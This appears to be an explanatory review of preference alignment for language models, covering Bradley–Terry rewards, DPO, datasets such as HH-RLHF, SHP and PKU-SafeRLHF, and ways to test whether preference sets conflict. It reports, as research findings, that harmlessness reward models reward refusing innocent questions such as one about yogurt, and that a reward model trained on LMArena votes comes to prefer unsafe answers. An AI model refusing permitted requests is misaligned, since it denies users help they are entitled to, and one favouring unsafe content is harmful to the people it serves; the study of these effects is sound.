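# Aligning one language model to many tasks when human preferences differ between them

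## Preference data, domains and preference types

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model toward the answers people want. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) point out in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that bias, factual errors and unsafe content often remain after both stages. Preference alignment is meant to reduce these problems.

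A single model usually has to do many jobs, such as answering cooking questions, summarising documents and refusing to help with a burglary. People judge these jobs by different standards, so developers have to fit one model to several sets of judgements. Whether the model can satisfy all of them depends on how the standards differ.

### How a model learns from preferences

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. Researchers call the response that a judge marked as better "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judge may be a paid annotator, a crowd of forum voters or another language model. A preference set is a collection of pairs, or a reward, that expresses one standard of judgement. Preferences suit questions without a right answer. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of which of two poems is better.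 Where a right answer exists, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can compute the reward by checking the answer.

Learning from pairs requires a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

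$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a probability of about 95%. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

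Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding an amount to them that depends only on the prompt does not change the result. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent and show that they lead to the same best model. Scores from different domains therefore have no common zero, so a 4 for a recipe and a 2 for a summary do not mean that the recipe is better. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) lists avoiding this problem as one advantage of training reward models on absolute ratings.

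The hidden score is also an assumption. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) considers the possibility that real comparisons do not follow the scoring model. Pooling judgements made by different standards can easily produce data that no single score fits exactly.

Once there is a reward, developers can train the language model against it. In this setting they call the model a policy and write it π(*y* | *x*), the probability it gives to response *y* after prompt *x*. The standard objective is

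$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally the same model before preference training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, because a high score may mean very little for answers that are far from them.

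Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

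Here *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

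The quantity β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, and the gap of 1 between them implies a 73% chance that a judge will agree with the label. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly change its weights the most, and the effect shrinks as the gap grows. The drift penalty still applies, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it enters through the reference model.

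The margin is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and it is commonly computed in two ways. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The first is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, which are measured against a fixed base model. A margin of zero means that the policy favours the chosen response no more than the base model did. The second leaves out the base model and compares the two responses' average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), which shows which response the policy itself favours. A policy can improve on the first measure and still favour the rejected response on the second. Like many experiments in this field, the paper's experiments train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed.

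### Three sources of difference

Two sets of preference data can disagree because their prompts come from different domains (subject areas or kinds of task). Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford assembled a preference dataset from Reddit forums. Moderators of the askhistorians forum expect answers to cite sources, but on most of the other forums in the dataset, most answers cite nothing and still collect votes. The researchers advise against training a preference model on cooking questions and then using it on questions about cars.

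Preference datasets can also differ in preference type, the quality being judged. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare the same two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the preference type changes while the domain stays the same. Two preference types may be nearly the same. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06, so verbosity barely predicts how helpful annotators found a response.

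Preferences also differ between the people judging. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. Their researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even people who shared a standard disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. This disagreement reflects both carelessness and taste. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both, but still removed about 10% of their samples because the annotators disagreed too much.

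Preference datasets often differ in who judged them as well as in domain and preference type. Paid crowdworkers judged one well-known dataset and Reddit users another, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. When the two datasets disagree, the cause may be the domain or the judges.

### When one model can satisfy every standard

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contains two instructions for a language model acting as judge. In one, the judge must decide whether a response is offensive, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives weighty advice without modesty or care. In the other, it must predict which of two Reddit answers will get more upvotes, with a reminder that people also vote for what is interesting and entertaining. A joke could do well under the Reddit instruction and badly under the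 other. Whether that is a problem for a single model depends on where the joke appears. The examples in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a baking forum: "Why won't my bread rise?" | The likely cause, with a joke about yeast on strike | The likely cause, stated plainly | A, by forum votes |
| In a medical chat: "My chest has hurt since this morning." | Advice to get urgent care, with a joke | Advice to get urgent care, stated plainly | B, by the standard of careful advice |
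| "How do I open a locked car without the key?" | Step-by-step instructions | A suggestion to call a locksmith | A for helpfulness, B for harmlessness |

The bread and chest-pain rows reward opposite habits, but they do not contradict each other, because a reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. One reward function can score jokes up on baking forums and down in medical chats, and one policy can follow it if the prompt shows which situation applies. But "Is it normal to feel dizzy after a run?" could come from a forum or from a patient. Unless the developer adds a cue, such as an instruction before the user's message, the same prompt is judged by both standards and the model cannot tell which one applies.

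In the locked-car example, by contrast, no single score can agree with both standards, because it must rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them. If a developer pools the labels and they split evenly, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the two responses equal reward. Someone has to decide how much each quality counts. But the trade-off is unavoidable only if no available response does well enough on both. A third response might explain what a roadside service will do and which proof of ownership to have ready, which would make it more helpful than B and less risky than A.

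Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. Crowdworkers either asked the model for assistance and picked the more helpful response, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. Preference models trained mainly on one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. But models trained on a mixture learned both, and the larger ones were much less sensitive to the mixture's proportions, so the two objectives seem less opposed than the first result suggests. The most likely explanation is that harmful requests look different from ordinary ones. Bhandari and colleagues checked the core helpful and harmless subsets and found that under 1% of prompts overlapped and that no pair appeared with its label reversed. If so, a model trained on one subset learns to favour complying or refusing, and wrongly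 applies that preference to the other subset's prompts.

The PKU-SafeRLHF data is a harder case because each pair of responses has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two labels can favor different responses. Despite these conflicts, Ji and colleagues substantially improved a model on both measures by training it on both kinds of label. It beat its earlier version in 87.8% of comparisons on helpfulness and 92.5% on harmlessness.

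### Datasets

Six public datasets account for much of the research:

- HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues, holds conversations between crowdworkers and language models, in separate helpful and harmless parts; *Pref-CTRL* (2026) puts it at 161,000 training pairs.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has about 385,000 pairs of human-written comments from 18 Reddit forums, and counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than its rival and still has the higher score.
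- PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall choice, and sorts harms into 19 categories.
- HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, which at least three annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, which OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
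- Reddit TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues, has 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, judged by how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it.

SHP uses its timestamp rule because early comments collect more votes by being seen for longer. Votes are still a rough guide, because public scores draw more votes to comments already ahead, and the winning comment may not be the more factual one. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback contain ratings, which researchers turn into pairs by picking a quality and marking the response rated higher on it as chosen. The same two responses can therefore be ranked in opposite orders, depending on the quality picked.

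Developers often combine such datasets. The reward-model training data in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) combines eight sources and nearly 800,000 pairs. UltraFeedback supplies about 43% of them and PKU-SafeRLHF about 3%, so unless someone reweights the data, UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings count for far more than PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. A dataset's name is a poor guide to what it rewards, and some datasets contradict others. Partly for this reason, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, learn readable descriptions of preference data.

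### Why developers add preference sets later

In practice, preference datasets arrive at different times, so developers can't use the simplest approach, which is to gather them all and train once. A company may move into a new domain or discover a fault that its existing data does not cover, and collecting human judgements is slow and expensive. Retraining from scratch each time takes computing power and time, and *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) cites data privacy as another obstacle.

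Sometimes the original preference data is unavailable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Anyone adding a preference to a downloaded open model therefore cannot rebuild the original data mixture.

The alternative is staged training, on one preference set after another. Zhang and colleagues built two test cases for it. In one, a model learns three tasks in turn: answering questions with HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts, and writing positive film reviews. In the other, it trains on the SHP forums in three groups. With DPO, each new stage usually takes the model from the end of the previous stage as its reference, so the policy starts with what it has learned and the loss penalises moving away from it. But the loss is computed only on the new set,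 so later training can weaken what the model learned from older pairs, an effect known as forgetting.

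## Why human preferences differ from task to task

Two preference datasets can differ in their prompts, in the responses on offer or in the judging. Movva and colleagues describe a dataset as the product of three probability distributions, one for each of these parts:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the responses, and *y* is the label that records the choice. A task's purpose shapes its prompts and what counts as a good answer. How the developer generates responses limits what judges can choose between. Community norms, the instructions given to annotators and the ease of checking an answer all affect the label.

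Real datasets usually differ in several of these respects at once, so a difference in preferences can rarely be traced to a single cause. The few comparisons that hold at least one of them fixed are the most informative.

### Finding out what a dataset rewards

A reward model can predict which response people will choose without showing why. Movva and colleagues developed a method that describes the reasons in ordinary words and separates measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the two responses in a pair, such as whether they reflect traditional or secular values. If both responses in every pair reflect the same values, the data cannot show which values people prefer. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose.

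The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe how the responses differ, for example in their use of emojis. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
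3. Estimate how well each feature predicts people's choices, using a logistic regression that controls for length.

The regression has the form

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where *y* = 1 means that the judge chose response A, *z*<sub>j</sub> is the value of feature *j*, and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive β<sub>j</sub> means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, at equal length. The researchers convert this into a change in win rate, the number of percentage points by which the feature makes a response more or less likely to win.

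Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena, a public website (also called Chatbot Arena) where visitors vote between two models' answers. It was only 30% for HH-RLHF, so short descriptions leave much of that dataset unexplained. In another dataset, Community Alignment, some annotators wrote down their reasons. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of answers, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

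The features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. If answers with headings also tend to be more thorough, the regression may attribute the effect of thoroughness to the headings. A model trained on the data can learn the correlation whether or not it is causal. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, because correctness may largely determine which answer people choose and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore describe fairly subjective conversations.

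### The purpose of the task

People want different things from a code change and a short story. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, searched for the criteria that best predict which texts succeed in the real world. A code change succeeded if the project's maintainers accepted it. The strongest predictors of this included whether tests that used to pass still passed, and whether the accompanying message explained what had changed and why. For short stories on Reddit, the strongest predictors included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and a rhythm that works when the story is read aloud. For answers on a mathematics forum, they included being brief and leaving no gaps in the argument.

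Even the same texts can serve different purposes. A research paper may win a prize or attract many citations, but the criteria that predict prizes agree only moderately with those that predict citations (a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order). Some of this difference may come from the judges, since a small committee awards a prize and a whole field produces the citations.

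Annotators may also mark down a feature because it doesn't help with the request. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise the subject everywhere, even in answers to people who ask about it.

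### The norms of the community

Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives some of their results. PRISM consists of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and the Reddit data is a newer version of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP).

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
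| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Offers practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
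| Reddit | Replies with a joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |

The autoencoder learned separate features for each dataset, so to compare datasets directly, the researchers had a language model check for the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Some preferences were widely shared, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, but others reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it was the largest disadvantage of all the features compared. The datasets generally fell into two groups, with Reddit and LMArena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other.

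The results on refusals matter most for safety. The LMArena refusals with the strongest feature values were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests. The competing answer often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. This is probably because LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests, and someone who makes a toxic request usually wants it fulfilled. Many of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were instead trying to provoke bad behaviour so that they could mark it as harmful. The two datasets differ in community, purpose and instructions, so the effects of these three factors cannot be separated.

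Movva and colleagues then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They trained one on LMArena data and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised safety accuracy to 46.2% without significantly changing accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following. The safety problem came largely from a small, identifiable group of pairs, which a developer could correct without discarding the rest.

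Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared datasets by a different route. They started with a list of 40 traits, such as politeness and confidence, and had a language model decide which response in each pair showed more of each trait. They then calculated a "strength" for each trait:

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait, and *a* is the share of those pairs in which people chose the response with more of it. Strength runs from −1 to 1. In 10,000 LMArena conversations, structured formatting had the highest strength, 0.17. The responses differed in structure in about 71% of pairs, which implies that voters chose the more structured one in about 62% of those pairs. Refusing had a strength of only −0.05, because traits that seldom differ between responses have low strength.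 This is compatible with the large penalty Movva and colleagues found when refusals do occur.

PRISM's annotators and LMArena's voters had the same preferences on length, confidence and factual correctness, but PRISM's annotators preferred more polite and less casual language. This agrees with Movva and colleagues' results on tone, although the two teams identified features differently.

Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and an AI model judged the same responses. All three preferred longer answers, with strengths of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for the AI model. Changing the judges therefore changed the size of the preference but not its direction. The reversals between Reddit and HH-RLHF are much larger and probably reflect more than the judges' expertise.

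### How far quality can be checked or put into words

A program can check some of the qualities people care about, such as whether code runs. A person can write down others that a program cannot easily check, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. Some qualities, such as elegance, are hard even to describe. Spangher and colleagues measured how much each kind of quality contributes to preferences in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

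The dataset consists of 42 prediction tasks built from 317 million existing judgements on 2.8 million texts, rather than from annotators' comparisons of texts. Some judgements came from gatekeepers, such as conference reviewers or software maintainers, who accept or reject each submission. Others came from experts who select the best works from a pool, or from communities whose members vote, follow or cite.

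For each task, the researchers built three predictors:

- The verifiable predictor uses only computer programs that check the text.
- The articulable predictor adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text.
- The full predictor is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, with the criteria scores available to it.

The articulability gap is how much better the full predictor performs than the articulable one. It may reflect tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state.

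AUC measures how often a predictor ranks a randomly picked success above a randomly picked failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, the articulable predictor reached 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. These are 0.165 and 0.292 above guessing, so written criteria account for about 57% of the full predictor's improvement over guessing.

By this measure, people could put at least 85% of predictable preferences into words in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Some tasks fell well below their domain's figure. In a coding task, the written criteria missed up to 28% of the predictable preference. Programs alone captured 13–80%, depending on the domain.

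Even in mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong, preferences can depend on more than correctness. Programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer a forum user would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.65. Perhaps most of the competing answers were correct, so users chose by clarity and brevity.

For humour, written criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on Reddit's jokes forum, and misdirection was among the strongest criteria. A developer could therefore describe a good joke to an AI judge fairly well. A simple program would not be an adequate test, because programs could check only about a third of what the written criteria captured, the lowest share of any domain.

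How easily preferences could be put into words depended on the kind of judgement as well as the subject. Experts' selections were the easiest and community votes the hardest. For fiction, written criteria captured everything predictable about experts' best-of lists, but only 57% of what was predictable about upvotes. The gap between what was predictable and what written criteria captured also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits the idea that large groups develop shared norms that nobody has written down.

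A gap remained even after the researchers searched until new criteria added little, improved the wording and tried stronger AI judges. For the WritingPrompts stories, they estimated that unlimited further searching would raise the articulable predictor's score only to 0.668. Removing clues unrelated to quality could lower the full predictor's score to about 0.73, which would shrink the gap but not close it. The researchers may still have missed some criteria or worded them badly. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert might do better. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge.

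The size of the gap suggests how much a written rubric can help in training a model. In one test, the articulable and full predictors each predicted which paper in a group would be highly cited. When only one was right, it was the full predictor about four times out of five. A rubric will probably work better for code than for fiction or peer review, where a model needs examples of what people chose.

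### The responses on offer

Annotators can choose only between the responses they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models set to produce varied output, while Community Alignment told a single model to write four responses with diverse values.

Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. On abortion, for example, one response might give substantive information while another declined to discuss it. Community Alignment's responses had a more consistent style and differed in content, such as whether they were optimistic or critical. This comparison uses only the responses, so the annotators' tastes cannot explain the difference between the two datasets, though differences between the prompts might explain part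 of it.

PRISM can show that people dislike evasive answers, but it shows less about which values they prefer in substantive ones. If a preference is missing from a dataset, people may be indifferent, or the responses they compared may never have differed in that way. Developers can check for such differences before they pay for labels, because the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method need only the responses.

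### Instructions and the way labels are produced

PKU-SafeRLHF gives the clearest evidence that the question annotators are asked affects their judgments. It has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and only the question changes between the two. But written instructions do not guarantee a shared standard. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

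Some human preference data involves no instructions. SHP infers its labels from Reddit scores, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found in *Human or Synthetic?* that it made poor training data for a chat assistant. They trained three open models of 7–8 billion parameters on different preference datasets, matching the number of pairs that a given budget would buy. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

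Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistants' responses under explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on SHP levelled off or got worse, and in all three model families they fell below the untrained model. HH-RLHF's training data gave results between the two, although it came from the same source as the test questions. Matching the subject matter was therefore not enough to make a dataset the best choice.

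Banerjee and colleagues suggest three explanations for SHP's failure. Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. The responses are forum comments, so a model that imitates them picks up a style unsuited to an assistant. Models trained on SHP also produced answers of unusually variable length, possibly because the data gave them a less consistent target.

The researchers tried to fix the SHP data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair of comments per post, and requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score. None of the model families caught up. This makes the choice of forums an unlikely cause, but the experiment does not separate the effect of unreliable votes from that of forum style. The test also favours answers that resemble an assistant's. SHP may still be a good record of what Reddit users like, and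 it might help a model meant to write Reddit comments.

### Disagreement within a single dataset

People also disagree when they judge the same responses under the same instructions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair, and they disagreed about the better response in 39% of cases. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each pair, and they disagreed in 24%. Both figures exclude pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or saw a tie. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

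The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, which each response interprets differently | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
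| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are reasonable differences of opinion, and carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. Movva and colleagues found a similar split in the Community Alignment dataset, where annotators on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

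Differences between domains have to be judged against this disagreement. If one person prefers a short answer about cooking and another prefers a long answer about cars, they may simply have different tastes. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable. Random labelling mistakes weaken an average preference but do not normally reverse it, so a reversal like the one for jokes on Reddit and in HH-RLHF is good evidence of a real difference. That difference could still come from a different mix of people. If one dataset included more people who prefer lists and the other included more who prefer paragraphs, their average preferences could be opposite even if the task were the same.

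Combining labels by majority vote hides disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label did not fix this. Such a model's score therefore does not show whether a preference is widely shared or held by a narrow majority.

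## Testing how far two preference sets conflict

A developer can estimate how far two preference sets conflict before training a policy on them. Four checks are useful, though any of them can mislead on its own. In order of increasing effort, they are comparing the text of the datasets, comparing the scores of two reward models, testing each reward model on the other set, and training another reward model on both sets together.

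### Shared prompts and reversed labels

The check that takes the least compute requires no training. The developer looks for prompts that appear in both sets, then for response pairs with opposite labels in the two sets. Exact matching misses reworded prompts, so it helps to compare embeddings as well.

If the two sets give the same pair opposite labels, they contradict each other on that pair, but some reversals are only ordinary disagreement between annotators. The reversal rate means little until the developer compares it with how often two annotators within one set disagree.

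Finding no reversals is only weak evidence that two preference sets are compatible. The core helpful and harmless subsets of HH-RLHF pass this check, but training may still not find a reward function that fits both, and users will send prompts that fall between the two subsets. For example, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" is a sensible safety question that also resembles a request for a poison recipe.

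### Agreement between two reward models

When two sets share few prompts, a developer can instead compare their standards on new responses, using one reward model for each set. Public reward models exist for many common datasets. A model that has had no preference training writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer counts how often the two reward models rank a pair of responses in the same order. Identical standards would give 100% agreement, and unrelated ones 50%. Below 50%, the reward models tend to rank pairs in opposite orders.

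Lee, Cho and Park (2026) made this measurement in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a paper on training one model to balance several preference types. One of their datasets, BeaverTails, consists largely of harmful requests.

| Prompts | Preference types compared | Pairs ordered alike | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
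| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit TL;DR | The same, with another quality model | 43.8% | −0.185 |

In dialogue, the response that scored higher on harmlessness usually scored lower on helpfulness. In summarisation, quality and faithfulness scores were less strongly related, so a summary could do well on both. Later training matched this prediction. Using the second quality model, Lee and colleagues trained one policy to follow different weightings of the two scores, and its summaries barely changed with the weighting. Even when they trained a separate policy for each weighting, the results differed only slightly.

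The figures come from reward models, which can be wrong about what people want. The harmlessness model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. Some of the conflict on HH-RLHF prompts therefore comes from a fault in one reward model. That fault can't explain all the conflict, because agreement was just as low on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right. But the helpfulness model was trained only on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, so its scores for responses to harmful requests may be unreliable too.

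The humour classifier favours brief, casual replies and the helpfulness model favours detailed ones, so comparing their scores may reflect length more than humour. The result also depends on which responses the language model writes. If it never writes an answer that is both safe and useful, safety and usefulness will look more opposed than they are.

### Training on one set and testing on another

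A more direct test is to train a reward model on each set of human labels and measure how often it predicts people's choices in every other set. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) did this in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* with three sets of judgements about jokes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time: votes on Reddit, comparisons by annotators hired through Scale AI, and comparisons by visitors to the website Humor Arena.

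| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Scores are best compared within each column, because some sets are harder to predict than others. The model trained on Scale AI's annotators, for example, predicted Reddit's votes better than its own annotators' held-out judgements. Transfer also depended on direction. The Scale AI model predicted 72% of Reddit's choices, but the Reddit model was almost useless on Scale AI's data. A developer who tested only one direction could have concluded that the two audiences had either a lot in common or nothing. Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that some preferences, such as a liking for clear punchlines, are shared and that others are specific to one community.

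Accuracy well below 50% is the clearest sign of opposition, because it means the model has learned to prefer what the other set rejects. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, where they trained separate reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF. On dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness models chose correctly 95.8% of the time and the helpfulness models 0.2%. On innocent questions that sound dangerous, the figures were 5.8% and 91.4%. The harmlessness models had mostly learned to prefer refusing, and the helpfulness models to prefer complying, whether or not the request was dangerous.

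The same study shows that a test's name doesn't reliably show what the test rewards. Some helpfulness tests offer a choice between a polished answer that doesn't follow the instruction and a plainer one that does. On four such tests, the harmlessness models scored 64–74% and the helpfulness models 21–41%.

A score that drops but stays above 50% is harder to interpret. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) translated Reddit questions and answers into other languages and kept the original votes as labels. On the legal advice forum, a reward model trained in English predicted 60% of the choices in Korean, while one trained in Korean predicted 69%. Since the votes were the same, the nine-point loss came from unfamiliar text, not a different standard.

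They also prove a limit on this kind of loss. If one true reward function applies in both domains, then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

Here ε<sub>S</sub> and ε<sub>T</sub> are the reward model's errors in the domain it was trained on and in the new one. *W*<sub>1</sub> measures the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses, and *K* limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. The bound does not hold if people in the two domains want different things, because then no single true reward function exists.

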